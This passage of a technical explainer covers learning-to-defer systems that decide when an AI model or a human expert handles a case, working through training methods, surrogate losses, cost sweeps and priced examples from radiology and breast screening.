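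The objective treats all the people in the file as one average decision-maker. Gao and colleagues also give a version that chooses among individuals, each with their own cost. It estimates each person's propensities separately and also divides by the probability that this person would have received this case. This requires assuming that the recorded facts explain who got which case. In their simulation of five labellers, with accuracies between 0.7 and 1 and costs between 0 and 0.4, the router tended to favour those whose accuracy minus cost was highest.

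Both versions assume that people will decide future cases as the people in the file did. Once a router is running, people also stop deciding the cases that the policy keeps, so the new records no longer show how well people would do on those cases. Gao and colleagues leave learning from such mixed records to future work. One remedy would be to keep sending a small random share of cases to people, at a cost of C(x) each, so that the estimate of H(x) stays current.

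### Training in two stages or jointly

In two-stage training, the designer first trains the policy to earn the highest weighted reward over all cases, as though it would decide all of them, then freezes it and trains the router. In joint training, the designer trains the policy and the router together to optimize the full sum.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference between two-stage and joint training with a sketch of customers scattered on a plane. A promotion persuades some of them to buy and has no effect on the others. The policy must separate the two groups with a single straight line, but no such line sorts every customer correctly. A human expert can sort them all correctly, but at a cost. Two-stage training finds a compromise line that makes mistakes on both sides of the plane. The router, also a straight line, can't isolate those mistakes, so it may send every customer to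 the expert. Joint training can fit the policy's line to one side of the plane and send only the other side to the expert.

Suppose the sketch shows 60 customers on the left and 40 on the right. The expert is always right, and the compromise line is right for 80% of customers on each side. Another line classifies every customer on the left correctly but is useless on the right.

| Human cost | Two-stage | Joint |
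|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85 (all to the expert) | 94 (right side to the expert) |
| 0.30 | 80 (none to the expert) | 88 (right side to the expert) |
| 0.50 | 80 (none to the expert) | 80 (either arrangement) |

At a cost of 0.15, the expert nets 0.85 per customer and the compromise line nets 0.80, so the two-stage router defers everything. At 0.30, the expert nets 0.70, so the router defers nothing. In both cases, it uses only one of the two. The jointly trained system nets 100 − 40C in total as long as it specializes, and specializing is worthwhile until C reaches 0.5. The cost of human time therefore affects what the policy should learn as well as which cases it should defer.

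Joint training has no such advantage when the policy is flexible enough to fit both sides, because the first stage finds a policy that joint training could not improve. Mozannar and Sontag made a similar argument for classification in 2020, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* later gave the first theoretical analysis of the benefit of joint training. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the project as a study of how to allocate a model's limited capacity, how to manage with few recorded human predictions, and how to train with substitute loss functions.

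### Results at a human cost of 0.3

To score a policy fairly, researchers need to know the reward for every possible action, which real decision records never include. Gao and colleagues therefore converted datasets with known labels into decision problems. Each item can have several correct labels. The decision-maker picks one label and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For a photograph of trees and a beach, "beach" receives 1 and "sea" receives 0. The training data include only the chosen label and its reward.

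Scene has 2,407 images with 6 possible labels, and TMC has 28,596 texts with 22. Neither comes with human decisions, so the researchers simulated three experts in two ways. In the "varied" version, each expert was a separate model trained on 30% of the data with all the labels visible, so its accuracy differed from item to item. In the "uniform" version, the experts were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on every item. The third dataset, MLC, has 695 images that 18 real crowd workers had labelled. Each human decision reduced the reward by 0.3, and the table gives the average total net reward on the test items.

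| | Scene, varied | Scene, uniform | TMC, varied | TMC, uniform | MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 341.3 | 294.8 | 4,919.5 | 3,435.1 | 53.8 |
| AI-only | 376.3 | 358.1 | 5,543.7 | 4,438.1 | 66.5 |
| Combined, two-stage | 379.2 | 364.7 | 5,642.9 | 4,361.5 | 77.1 |
| Combined, joint | 423.3 | 391.9 | 5,736.1 | 4,513.6 | 79.2 |

The jointly trained system has the highest average in every column. It gained 12% and 9% over AI-only on Scene, 3% and 2% on TMC, and 19% on MLC. These gains are significant on Scene and MLC but not on TMC, so Gao and colleagues' own tests only partly support their claim that the jointly trained team does significantly better than either party alone. The gain over two-stage training is significant only on Scene. Two-stage training significantly beat AI-only on MLC but not on Scene or TMC, and its average was lower than AI-only's in one TMC test.

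The version that chooses among individual experts had a higher average than ordinary joint training in all four simulated tests. Only the largest increase, from 4,513.6 to 4,935.1 on TMC with uniform experts, was significant. Those experts differed widely in accuracy, so picking the right one mattered more.

Gao and colleagues set the cost of human labeling at 0.3 per image because it made the algorithm cost-effective and left room for humans and the algorithm to complement each other; they did not base it on wages. On MLC, this choice determined whether human-only or AI-only looked better. Workers earned about 85 on the test set before the charge, compared with the policy's 66.5, but labeling all of the roughly 104 images cost about 31. Human-only would have beaten AI-only at any cost below about 0.18 per image.

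The MLC policy was also a very small neural network, with two hidden units. When the researchers gave it eight, AI-only rose to 77.7, two-stage training to 86.3 and joint training to 86.4. The advantage of joint over two-stage training shrank from 2.1 to 0.1, as the straight-line example would suggest. The larger network alone earned almost as much as the smaller network with human help, 77.7 compared with 79.2. An organisation should therefore check whether a slightly better model would do as well before it pays for reviewers.

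### The 2025 revision

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga revised the paper in November 2025. According to the new abstract, the method is now robust to misspecified models of both human behaviour and reward. The 2023 objective lacked this protection because a mistaken propensity directly distorts the weights.

The doubly robust estimator is commonly used for this purpose. It adds a model that predicts the reward of every action. It starts with the predicted reward of the policy's actions, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded actions. The estimate remains accurate if either the propensities or the reward model is wrong, but not if both are. In the two-action example, mistaken propensities of 0.6 and 0.4 lowered the weighted estimate to 0.75. With a correct reward model, the errors are zero and the estimate is 0.9 again. If the propensities are right but the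 model wrongly predicts 0.5 for both actions, the correction adds 0.4 and the estimate is still 0.9. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.81.

The revised abstract also reports that sending only a small fraction of cases to people can bring substantial improvements, though it gives no figures. It attributes the gains to differences in how humans and AI behave. The finding is plausible, since in the previous section's three-group example, the hard tenth of cases accounted for half the errors that deferral could prevent.

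### When every case has a correct label

Most earlier research on learning to defer assumed richer data, with both the correct label and the human's answer for each training case. There is then no missing reward to estimate, because one can check directly whether the model and the human were right. This assumption fits tumour images with biopsy results better than it fits decisions about interest rates.

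Training is the hard part in this setting because the aim is to minimize errors plus fees, but the error count changes in jumps and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model gives the best possible rule.

Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. A classifier with 100 labels gets 101 outputs, and the system defers when the extra output is the largest. With no fee, the loss on a training case is

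−log p(correct label) − log p(defer),

where the second part counts only if the human was right. Every case pushes up the output for its correct label, and the cases that the human got right also push up "defer". In the ideal solution, each label's output is proportional to the probability of that label, and the "defer" output to the human's chance of being right. If the likeliest label has a probability of 0.8 and the human is right 90% of the time, "defer" wins, as it should when human time is free.

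Verma and Nalisnick found in 2022 that this loss gives poorly calibrated estimates of how often the human errs. They proposed training a separate yes-or-no output for each label, plus one for whether the human will be right. Their version also assumed no fee for deferring to the human.

### Why some losses fail when deferral is expensive

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), examined what happens when each deferral has a fixed fee c in addition to the human's errors. In the version of the 2020 loss they analysed, the fee adds c × [−log p(label)] for every possible label, including the wrong ones, so training rewards the model for keeping some probability on wrong answers. This is known as label smoothing and can help in small amounts, but here the amount increases with the fee.

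When the correct label is certain and the human gets it wrong, the ideal output is (1 + c)/(1 + Lc) for the correct label and c/(1 + Lc) for each wrong one, where L is the number of labels and c is the fee. With a fee of 0.5, these are 0.75 and 0.25 for two labels, but 0.029 and 0.010 for 100 labels. The correct label still has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent, but a model trained on a limited sample can easily rank the labels wrongly when the values are this close.

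Narasimhan and colleagues confirmed the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. As the fee rose from 0 to 1, the model's accuracy fell even on its own training images, so it was underfitting. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula, which is slightly tighter than the one in this test, avoids the smoothing on cases that the human gets right but still causes underfitting on the rest. Verma and Nalisnick's loss has a similar problem once a fee is added.

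These losses make the model less accurate when human decisions are expensive, which is when it has to handle more cases itself. On the benchmarks in the 2022 paper, models trained with either loss did worse at high fees than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. A cost comparison that uses these losses could therefore understate what a combined system can earn when fees are high.

Gao and colleagues' objective doesn't have this flaw, because the policy and the router have separate outputs and the fee C appears only in the human's term. When C rises, the router's d(x) falls and the policy's term gets a larger weight, 1 − d(x), in training, so the policy learns more from the cases it will have to decide. The objective's main statistical weakness is noise in the propensity weights, which a dataset with complete labels avoids.

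### Adding the fee after training

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two repairs, and in both the classifier never sees the fee. The first trains a network at zero fee to estimate the probability of each label and the probability that the human will err. The system then defers when

1 − (probability of the likeliest label) > (human's probability of error) + c.

This is the previous section's rule with estimates in place of the true values, and the same trained network works for any fee. Its excess loss over the best possible rule provably grows at most in proportion to the average error in the estimated label probabilities and in the estimate of the human's error rate.

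The second repair also trains a classifier at zero fee, then freezes it and trains only the "defer" output with the fee included. This output must learn whether the human's expected error plus the fee is lower than the classifier's expected error. In the ideal solution, it equals the classifier's expected error divided by the sum of the classifier's expected error, the human's expected error and the fee, and the system defers when the result is above one half. If the classifier errs on 20% of cases of a given kind, the human errs on 5% and the fee is 0.1, the result is 0.20/0.35 = 0.57, so the system defers to the human. At a fee of 0.2, the result is 0.20/0.45 = 0.44, so the classifier decides.

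Which repair works better depends on how good the probabilities are. On an artificial problem where the classifier could separate classes only with straight lines, its probabilities were poor, and training the "defer" output separately worked better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three collections of labelled images, the probabilities were good enough that the simple threshold did slightly better. Both repairs beat the earlier losses at most deferral rates on these image sets, especially when the system deferred few cases. The "experts" there were larger neural networks that could recognize only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. The experiments show that the repairs fix the training problem, but they don't measure the gain with human experts, whose errors may be harder to predict.

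The best policy can change with the fee, as the straight-line example shows, but a classifier frozen before the fee is added can't adjust. With a large network this may matter little, as the MLC results with eight hidden units suggest. With a small one, it may be worth retraining the policy at the actual fee, using a loss that doesn't underfit. Narasimhan and colleagues point to an older loss by Lee, Lin and Wahba as a candidate. The gap it leaves between the correct label and the others doesn't vanish as the number of labels grows, but the loss is awkward to optimize because it has sharp corners and constrains the outputs.

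Montreuil's thesis, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026), extends both approaches. It proves consistency guarantees for surrogate losses and studies how an attacker could manipulate the routing and how to defend against it. It also introduces methods for sending one case to several experts at once, in systems trained in either one stage or two. The fee applies to each expert consulted, so adding an expert is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds that expert's fee.

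## Testing the rule across a range of human costs

An organisation that knows how accurate its staff are, but not what an hour of their attention is worth, can run a cost sweep. This compares the human-only, AI-only and combined systems at several values of the human cost to find the values at which the best system changes. The sweep can also reveal a badly trained router, because the net reward at one cost limits what the net reward should be at other costs.

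### How to run a cost sweep

1. *Choose the costs.* Start at zero and continue until the router stops deferring. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, that should happen at a cost of 1 at the latest, and usually much earlier. Put several values near the cost at which human-only and AI-only tie, because the gain from combining them is largest there.
2. *Measure human-only and AI-only once.* Use test cases that played no part in training. The net reward of human-only at any other cost follows by subtraction, and that of AI-only stays the same.
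3. *Find the combined system's net reward at each cost.* One option is to retrain the policy and the router every time. The alternative is to keep one set of estimates and compare them with the new cost, which is faster but doesn't let the policy specialise.
4. *Record the deferral rate beside each net reward.*
5. *Mark the break-even costs.* These are the costs at which the combined system overtakes human-only, at which human-only and AI-only tie, and at which the combined system stops beating AI-only.
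6. *Repeat the sweep on several random splits of the data into training and test cases.* Subtract one arrangement's net reward from another's within each split, then average the differences. A split with hard test cases lowers every arrangement's reward, and the subtraction removes most of this shared variation.

We can use the deferral rate to check the training results. Suppose a system trained with a cost of 0.10 per deferral defers 40 of 100 cases and has a net score of 80. At a cost of 0.05, the same system would have a net score of 82, because the deduction for deferrals would fall from 4 to 2. So if the system trained at 0.05 has a net score of only 81, its training missed a better system that was already available.

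The combined system should also never do worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, since a router can always defer every case or none. A clear shortfall means the training went wrong or the estimates were poor.

### A sweep with real crowd workers

Gao and colleagues tested a range of human costs on Focus, a set of passages from biomedical journals that five crowd workers had labelled. The decision-maker classifies the opening segment of each passage and earns a reward of 1 for a correct label. The researchers held back 30% of the data for testing, repeated the experiment on five random splits, and trained a new system for each cost. The table shows the average total net reward. The error bars are ±4.2 for human-only, ±2.0 for AI-only, ±2.0 to ±2.2 for two-stage training and ±1.3 to ±1.9 for joint training.

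| Human cost | Human-only | AI-only | Combined, two-stage | Combined, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

The human-only score falls by 15 each time the cost rises by 0.05, so there must be 300 test cases. The workers were therefore right about 83.4% of the time and the policy about 77.1%. Human-only and AI-only tie when 250.3 − 300C = 231.2, which gives a break-even cost, C, of about 0.064. This equals the difference between the two accuracies because every case has the same cost.

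The jointly trained system adjusts roughly as it should when the human cost crosses this break-even. When human time is free, it does as well as the workers alone, and at a human cost of 0.5, it does as well as the policy alone. At costs of 0.05 and 0.1, its average is higher than both.

The evidence for complementarity is much stronger at a human cost of 0.1 than at 0.05. The joint system leads AI-only by 8.5 at 0.1, with error bars of 1.4 and 2.0, but its lead over human-only at 0.05 is 2.2, which is well within the error bars. Gao and colleagues nevertheless used 0.05 for their main test on this dataset.

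The joint system's net reward also rises from 237.5 to 239.7 when the human cost goes from 0.05 to 0.1. The best achievable net reward can't rise with the human cost. The system trained at 0.1 would net at least 239.7 at a cost of 0.05, and more if it defers any cases, so the system trained at 0.05 was not the best one available at that cost. The rise is about the size of the error bars and could be due to luck in training, but 237.5 probably understates what a combined system can earn at 0.05.

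Two-stage training has a more serious problem, because its router made almost no profitable use of the workers. When human time is free, always deferring earns 250.3, which is 19.1 more than the policy earns alone, but the two-stage system earns only 231.5. Its net reward stays within 0.3 of AI-only at every cost. Testing only at a cost of 0.3 or 0.5 would not have revealed the problem, because at those costs leaving everything to the policy does about as well as anything the researchers found.

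One possible cause is that the router learns from the same records as the policy. A policy looks better on the records it was fitted to than on new cases, so the router may overestimate how well the policy will do on new cases. But joint training uses the same records and still learned to defer, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The 2023 paper gives no deferral rates for this sweep, but its totals limit one of them. If 250.3 is the most that any system could earn at zero human cost, then the joint system trained at a cost of 0.1 deferred at most 106 of the 300 cases. With more deferrals, it would have earned over 250.3 when the cost was reduced to zero. With 106 deferrals, its lead of 8.5 over AI-only would last until the cost reached about 0.18, and with fewer it would last longer. The sweep includes no costs between 0.1 and 0.3, where the combined system stops being worthwhile,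 or between 0.05 and 0.1, where its advantage should peak.

### Training once for every cost

Training a new system for each cost takes time, and an organisation may no longer have its training data when the cost changes. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that trains only once. The paper uses the term "omnimechanism" for a model that works for many costs and many ways of scoring errors.

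For each available action, the model estimates the probability of every combination of final answer and correct answer. The actions might be to use the AI's answer, to ask a person who hasn't seen that answer, or to ask a person who has. The last two are separate actions because people's answers change when they see the AI's answer. Different ways of displaying the AI's answer can also be separate actions.

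To choose an action, the software calculates the expected reward of each one and subtracts the human cost from those that involve a person. Suppose the expected rewards are 0.70 for the AI, 0.74 for an unaided person and 0.76 for an assisted one. At a cost of 0.02, the assisted person is the best choice, with a net reward of 0.74. With the same model but a cost of 0.07, the assisted person's net reward is only 0.69, so the AI should decide.

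In each round of training, an auditing step searches for a rule and a cost at which the model's predicted average loss differs noticeably from the average loss in the records. The algorithm then adjusts the model to shrink that difference and repeats the search. The model only has to be right about the average losses of the rules being compared, not about every case. If no average is off by more than ε, the rule that looks best is guaranteed to be at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the comparison set, because its own loss may be ε higher than predicted and the other rule's ε lower. The bound also includes a small term for the randomness that the method adds to its choices.

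However, the guarantee can be loose. In an experiment with simulated people, Gao, Pang and colleagues set ε at 0.05, which allows a shortfall of 0.10. Many of the differences between arrangements in their tests are smaller than that. The guarantee also depends on the overlap assumption, which becomes harder to meet as the number of actions grows.

### Chest X-rays at four costs

For its test on chest X-rays, the team used the recorded judgements of 159 radiologists and replaced the auditing algorithm with an ordinary neural network. The researchers trained the network on 259 X-rays and tested it on another 65. The test covered two findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem in the heart or the middle of the chest).

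Radiologists and the AI both gave probabilities. The score is 1 minus the distance between the probability and the truth, so a report of 80% for a patient who has the condition scores 0.8. Each use of a radiologist costs the same with or without the AI's prediction. The table shows the number of X-rays that the system assigned to each option and the average score after subtracting the human cost.

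| Human cost | Finding | AI | Radiologist alone | AI-assisted radiologist | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 | 0.795 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal | 14 | 4 | 47 | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 30 | 29 | 6 | 0.763 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0.716 |
| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.768 |
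| 0.10 | Airspace opacity | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.697 |
| 0.10 | Cardiomediastinal | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0.768 |

The rule switches to the AI at different costs for the two findings because radiologists help much more with one than with the other. For airspace opacity, AI-assisted radiologists score 0.771 on average and the AI alone scores 0.697, so using a radiologist for every image is worth a cost of up to 0.074 per image. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, assisted radiologists score 0.743 and the AI alone scores 0.768, so using a radiologist for every image would lower the average score even before counting the cost of their time.

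We can also infer the model's predictions from the counts. For airspace opacity, the model predicted that a radiologist would help on 61 images. The predicted improvement was below 0.02 on 26 of them, between 0.02 and 0.05 on 30, and between 0.05 and 0.10 on five. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, it predicted some improvement on 51 images but less than 0.02 on all except one, so a small fee ended almost all human review of that finding.

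These predictions were too low for airspace opacity. When human time was free, using radiologists on 61 images raised the average score from 0.697 to 0.795, a gain of 0.104 per deferred image, but the model didn't predict a gain above 0.10 for any image. As a result, the system cut back on radiologists too quickly as the cost rose. The next table compares it with the zero-cost system, used unchanged at the higher costs.

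| Human cost | Airspace opacity, system adjusted to the cost | Airspace opacity, zero-cost system unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| 0.05 | 0.716 | 0.748 |
| 0.10 | 0.697 | 0.701 |

Adjusting to the cost lowered the net score at all three values. The sample of 65 images is small, but a similar problem appears in the experiment with simulated people. In sarcasm detection, the neural version consulted people on 9.9% of cases at zero cost and had a net score of 0.806. Unchanged at a cost of 0.2, it would have scored 0.786, while the adjusted system scored 0.777. But adjusting worked well for cardiomediastinal abnormality. The unchanged system's net score would have fallen from 0.768 to 0.752 at a cost of 0.02, while the adjusted system scored 0.767.

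The benchmark in the X-ray test may also make the method look better than it is. Gao, Pang and colleagues compared the method with the best single action for all images and both findings, and report average gains of 0.025 at zero cost, 0.028 at a cost of 0.02 and 0.010 at 0.05. A less restrictive benchmark would send every airspace image to an assisted radiologist and every cardiomediastinal image to the AI. The method beats this rule by about 0.012 at zero cost and 0.006 at 0.02, but does slightly worse at 0.05. This comparison is a little unfair to the method because we chose the rule after seeing the test scores. Still, much of the reported gain seems to come from treating the two findings separately, which a hospital could do without a learned policy.

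The scoring rule may also distort the comparison between radiologists and the AI, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of image have the condition. Someone who reports 70% each time averages a score of 0.58, while someone who reports 100% averages 0.70. If radiologists tend to report more or less extreme probabilities than the AI, part of a radiologist's apparent value will reflect that difference.

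### A deferral rate of zero can still involve people

The same researchers tested a range of costs for human revisions on house prices, using simulated people to make the revisions. A person first estimates the price of every house. The system then uses that estimate, uses one of two AI estimates, or asks the person to revise the first estimate with help from an AI. At zero cost, the system requested a revision in 29 of 1,044 cases. At a cost of 0.10, it requested none, but its average error was still 10.6%, compared with 13.4% for the better AI model alone.

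The sweep counts only the cost of revisions. At a cost of 0.10, the person has still looked at all 1,044 cases, and the system uses the person's first estimate in 70 of them. Gao, Pang and colleagues found that nearly all the gain came from choosing among the three estimates already available. A company that wanted to stop employing people to price houses would need a sweep that also counts the cost of the first estimate.

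### Changing the cost of an error

Yu and colleagues, whose model predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, varied the cost of a miss instead of the cost of a review. They raised the cost of missing a warm day from 1 to 500, while keeping the cost of a review at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 3. Only the ratios between costs affect a decision, so this is equivalent to fixing the cost of a miss and lowering the other two together. It therefore isn't a pure test of human cost, which would change the cost of a review while keeping the costs of both errors fixed.

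The learned router estimates the model's risk of error from several signals. When a miss cost 5, review raised the system's cost from 0.268 to 0.275 per day. Review lowered the system's cost by 19.2% when a miss cost 10, and by 78.4% when a miss cost 100. A router with accurate estimates would not have raised the cost when a miss cost 5, because it could have sent nothing to review.

The learned router's 78.4% saving is measured against a weak version of AI-only, which predicts a warm day only if the probability is above one half, even though a miss costs 33 times as much as a false alarm. That version costs about 2.63 per day, compared with 0.567 for the router. With a lower threshold, AI-only costs 0.596, and the router saves just 5%. A sweep that changes the cost of errors must therefore adjust AI-only's threshold at each step. Otherwise, the savings attributed to human review would include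 some that a different threshold could have achieved without it.

Chow's rule did better. When a miss cost 100, its daily cost was 0.416, 30% lower than that of the best version of AI-only. The learned router's deferral rates may explain why. As the cost of a miss rose, the share of days the router sent to review climbed from 1.7% to 44.0% and then stopped rising.

The published costs imply that the model alone misses 2.5% of days and gives false alarms on 4.8%. Since 55.4% of the test days were warm, it predicts a warm day 57.7% of the time and a safe day 42.3% of the time. When a miss cost only 1, the router sent 1.7% of days to review, all of them warm predictions, because reviewing a safe prediction then cost as much as the miss it might prevent. Adding that 1.7% to the 42.3% of days predicted safe gives the ceiling of 44.0%. So when a miss cost 100, the router was apparently sending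 every safe prediction to a reviewer, whether doubtful or obvious. Chow's rule sent 31% of days to review, so it must have left many of the obvious ones unreviewed.

The learned router might still be useful with a different model. Yu and colleagues tested it on 13 models, and it cost less than Chow's rule on six. They then built a simpler alternative, which corrects the model's confidence using its past errors and whether it predicted a warm or a safe day. Across 12 models, the simpler version cost an average of only 0.008 per day less than the full set of signals, and the confidence interval just included zero. Most of the learned router's benefit therefore seems to come from correcting badly calibrated confidence.

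### Changing the reviewer's accuracy

Yu and colleagues also varied the accuracy of a simulated reviewer from 70% to 100%. A router built for a perfect reviewer sends the same days to review whatever the reviewer's true accuracy, so its cost rises in a straight line as accuracy falls, from 0.567 per day with a perfect reviewer to 1.994 with one who is right 70% of the time. We can calculate from this line how accurate the reviewer must be for the router to be worthwhile, and the answer depends heavily on what we compare the router with.

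| What review has to beat | Measure | Accuracy the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software with an alarm threshold of one half | Cost | About 57% |
| Software with an alarm threshold of one half | Accuracy | About 93% |
| Software with a lower alarm threshold | Cost | About 99.4% |

The first figure is low because that software misses so many expensive warm days that even a poor reviewer saves money. The last figure is high because the better software already avoids most misses, leaving a reviewer little to save. A manager who saw only the first row could hire reviewers and end up with a system that costs several times more than if the threshold had been changed instead.

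The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on every day. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes when the water is close to 18°C, which is also when the model is least certain. If so, the sweep overstates how much real reviewers would help on those days.

### A fee sweep without people

In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of fees for consulting an expert on temperature forecasts for the German city of Jena. The experts are four linear regression models trained on earlier temperatures, not people. The system either issues its own forecast or uses one of theirs for a fee, and its cost is the squared error plus any fee.

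| Fee | Share of forecasts from an expert | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.502 |
| 0.4 | 75.3% | 2.843 |
| 0.8 | 60.6% | 3.078 |
| 1.6 | 39.9% | 3.319 |
| 3.2 | 13.7% | 3.752 |
| 6.4 | 0% | 4.183 |

Always consulting an expert costs about 2.50 plus the fee, and never consulting one costs about 4.18, so the two cost the same at a fee of roughly 1.7. The system's largest gain over the better of the two, about 0.78, comes at a fee of 1.6, the tested fee closest to that point. The fees in the Focus sweep were too widely spaced to show this peak.

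The check for carried-over systems also shows a small weakness here. At a fee of 0.8, the system's cost was 3.078. The choices it makes at a fee of 1.6 would have reduced that to 3.000, so it was consulting experts slightly too often at 0.8. It still had a lower cost than all eight competing methods at every fee below 6.4, and it tied with the best of them at 6.4.

Montreuil and colleagues report an error bar of 0.000 for their system at every fee, because the system is deterministic and they tested it three times on the same stretch of weather. Repeating the sweep over other periods would show how much the results vary from year to year. The sweep confirms that the arithmetic of deferral works, but it doesn't show how a person's forecasts would compare with the system's.

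### When the researcher chooses the costs

None of these sweeps used a measured human cost. Gao and colleagues say they chose 0.05 for their main Focus test because it produced complementarity. Yu and colleagues call their cost ratio illustrative. In the X-ray test, a cost of 0.02 means two hundredths of a diagnostic score, and the researchers don't convert it into minutes or money.

A sweep over chosen human costs can find the break-even cost. In the Focus data, the workers beat the policy at any cost below 0.064. The sweep can't show whether an organisation's own cost is below that, because it doesn't measure what the organisation pays for a label or how much damage a wrong label does.

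The number of costs at which a method wins also depends on which costs the researchers chose to test, so it isn't evidence of how often the method will win in practice. The jointly trained system had the highest average at two of the five Focus costs. If the researchers had tested only costs between 0.07 and 0.15, it would probably have won at all of them, and if they had started at 0.3, it would have won at none.

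A typical sweep also assumes that people stay equally accurate as the price of their decisions changes. An employer who pays less per case may get faster and less careful work, which would lower the reward from those decisions as well as their cost. Most sweeps also charge the same amount for every case. If the cases that benefit most from a person also take longest, charging the average price for each makes the combined system look better than it is.

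A rough measurement is often enough. An organisation could time its staff on a sample of cases, including some of the kind the router would send them, and estimate a low and a high value for the damage from an error. This gives a range of possible costs to mark on the sweep. If no break-even cost falls within that range, more precision would not change the decision. In the Focus example, a range of 0.10 to 0.15 would favour the combined system throughout, but a range of 0.15 to 0.30 would not settle the choice. The organisation would then need to test more costs in between and measure its own cost more carefully.

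## Medical imaging, where human time has been priced

Medical imaging allows a better test than trying a range of chosen costs, because much of the data needed to measure the human cost already exists. Image-reading software records how long a radiologist spends on an image, salaries give the price of that time, and health services publish the cost of a repeat scan or a biopsy. Researchers have also priced missed disease using legal settlements or the cost of later treatment and lost health.

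Most of this work concerns breast screening. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each one independently, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements.

### A US model of who should read mammograms

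Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, compared human-only ("expert-alone"), AI-only ("automation") and combined ("delegation") systems to find which costs a US healthcare organisation least per mammogram. In the combined system, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score and clears the woman if the score is below a threshold. A radiologist decides all other cases, so the AI never recalls anyone by itself.

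| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Radiologist, per mammogram | $167.04 |
| AI, per mammogram | $5.96 to $42.59 |
| Follow-up, per woman recalled | $1,224 to $2,612 |
| Litigation, per missed cancer | $756,156 to $1,157,866 |

The human-only cost is the radiologist's fee, plus the chance of a recall times the cost of follow-up, plus the chance of a missed cancer times the cost of litigation. The AI-only cost has the AI's fee in place of the radiologist's. In the combined system, the AI's fee applies to every woman and the radiologist's fee only to the women the AI doesn't clear.

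In the model, about 127 women in 100,000 have breast cancer. Radiologists catch 85.6% of the cancers and recall 9.5% of the healthy women. With the lower litigation cost and a mid-range follow-up cost, the human-only strategy costs about $489 per mammogram: $167 for the radiologist, $184 for follow-up and $138 for missed cancers.

Ahsen and colleagues then tested the arrangements on 25,657 real mammograms, using 18 algorithms from a public contest. When AI and litigation costs were low, the combined system with the best algorithm cost $343.69 per mammogram, compared with $497.92 for the human-only arrangement. When those costs were high, the figures were $456.53 and $553.10. The paper reports savings of 17.5% to 30.1%, but the upper figure calculated from its dollar amounts is 31.0%.

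The estimated savings may well be too high, because the $167.04 appears to be the price of the whole mammogram, including taking the picture. Someone still has to take the picture when an AI reads it. If the AI clears 60% of women, the modelled saving in radiologists' fees is about $100 per mammogram. But if reading accounts for only $30 of the $167.04, the true saving is $18.

The researchers also seem to have chosen each threshold using the same mammograms on which they measured costs. Cancer was more common in the contest data than in a normal population, so they repeatedly drew samples with a realistic cancer rate. If they kept all the healthy women, each sample had only about 32 cancers, and each missed cancer added about $30 to the average cost per mammogram. Much of the saving can therefore come from a threshold that happens to fall just below one or two of those cancers.

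The litigation cost is also doubtful. Ahsen and colleagues define it as an expected cost, which accounts for the chance that a woman sues and wins, but the figure they use is an average payout, as if every missed cancer led to one. That figure may still be a reasonable stand-in for the harm to the woman, which the model otherwise leaves out.

### How prevalence, liability and algorithm quality change the winner

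The effect of prevalence depends on what the organisation would do if nobody read the mammograms. Clearing every woman would cost the prevalence times the cost of litigation, or $960 per woman at the lower litigation figure. Recalling every woman would cost at least $1,224 per woman. The two costs are equal when the prevalence is the cost of follow-up divided by the cost of litigation. With the lower figures, this critical prevalence is 0.16%, above the actual prevalence of 0.127%.

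Below the critical prevalence, a radiologist adds value mainly by finding cancers. Above it, recalling everyone would be cheaper than clearing everyone, so the radiologist adds value mainly by sparing healthy women follow-up tests. If that value is less than the radiologist's fee, using AI alone is usually cheapest. The same hospital might therefore need different arrangements for different diseases or age groups.

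If the radiologist's decisions are worth the fee, the cheapest arrangement depends on the algorithm's accuracy. As accuracy improves, the cheapest option normally changes from human-only to the combined system and then to AI-only. When prevalence is low and the radiologist is not very accurate, it can change directly from human-only to AI-only. In the contest data, the combined system was cheapest with most of the 18 algorithms when AI and litigation costs were low, but only with the best four when they were high. None of the algorithms in the contest, whose results date from 2020, beat the radiologists. A better algorithm could make AI-only the cheapest arrangement at the same prices.

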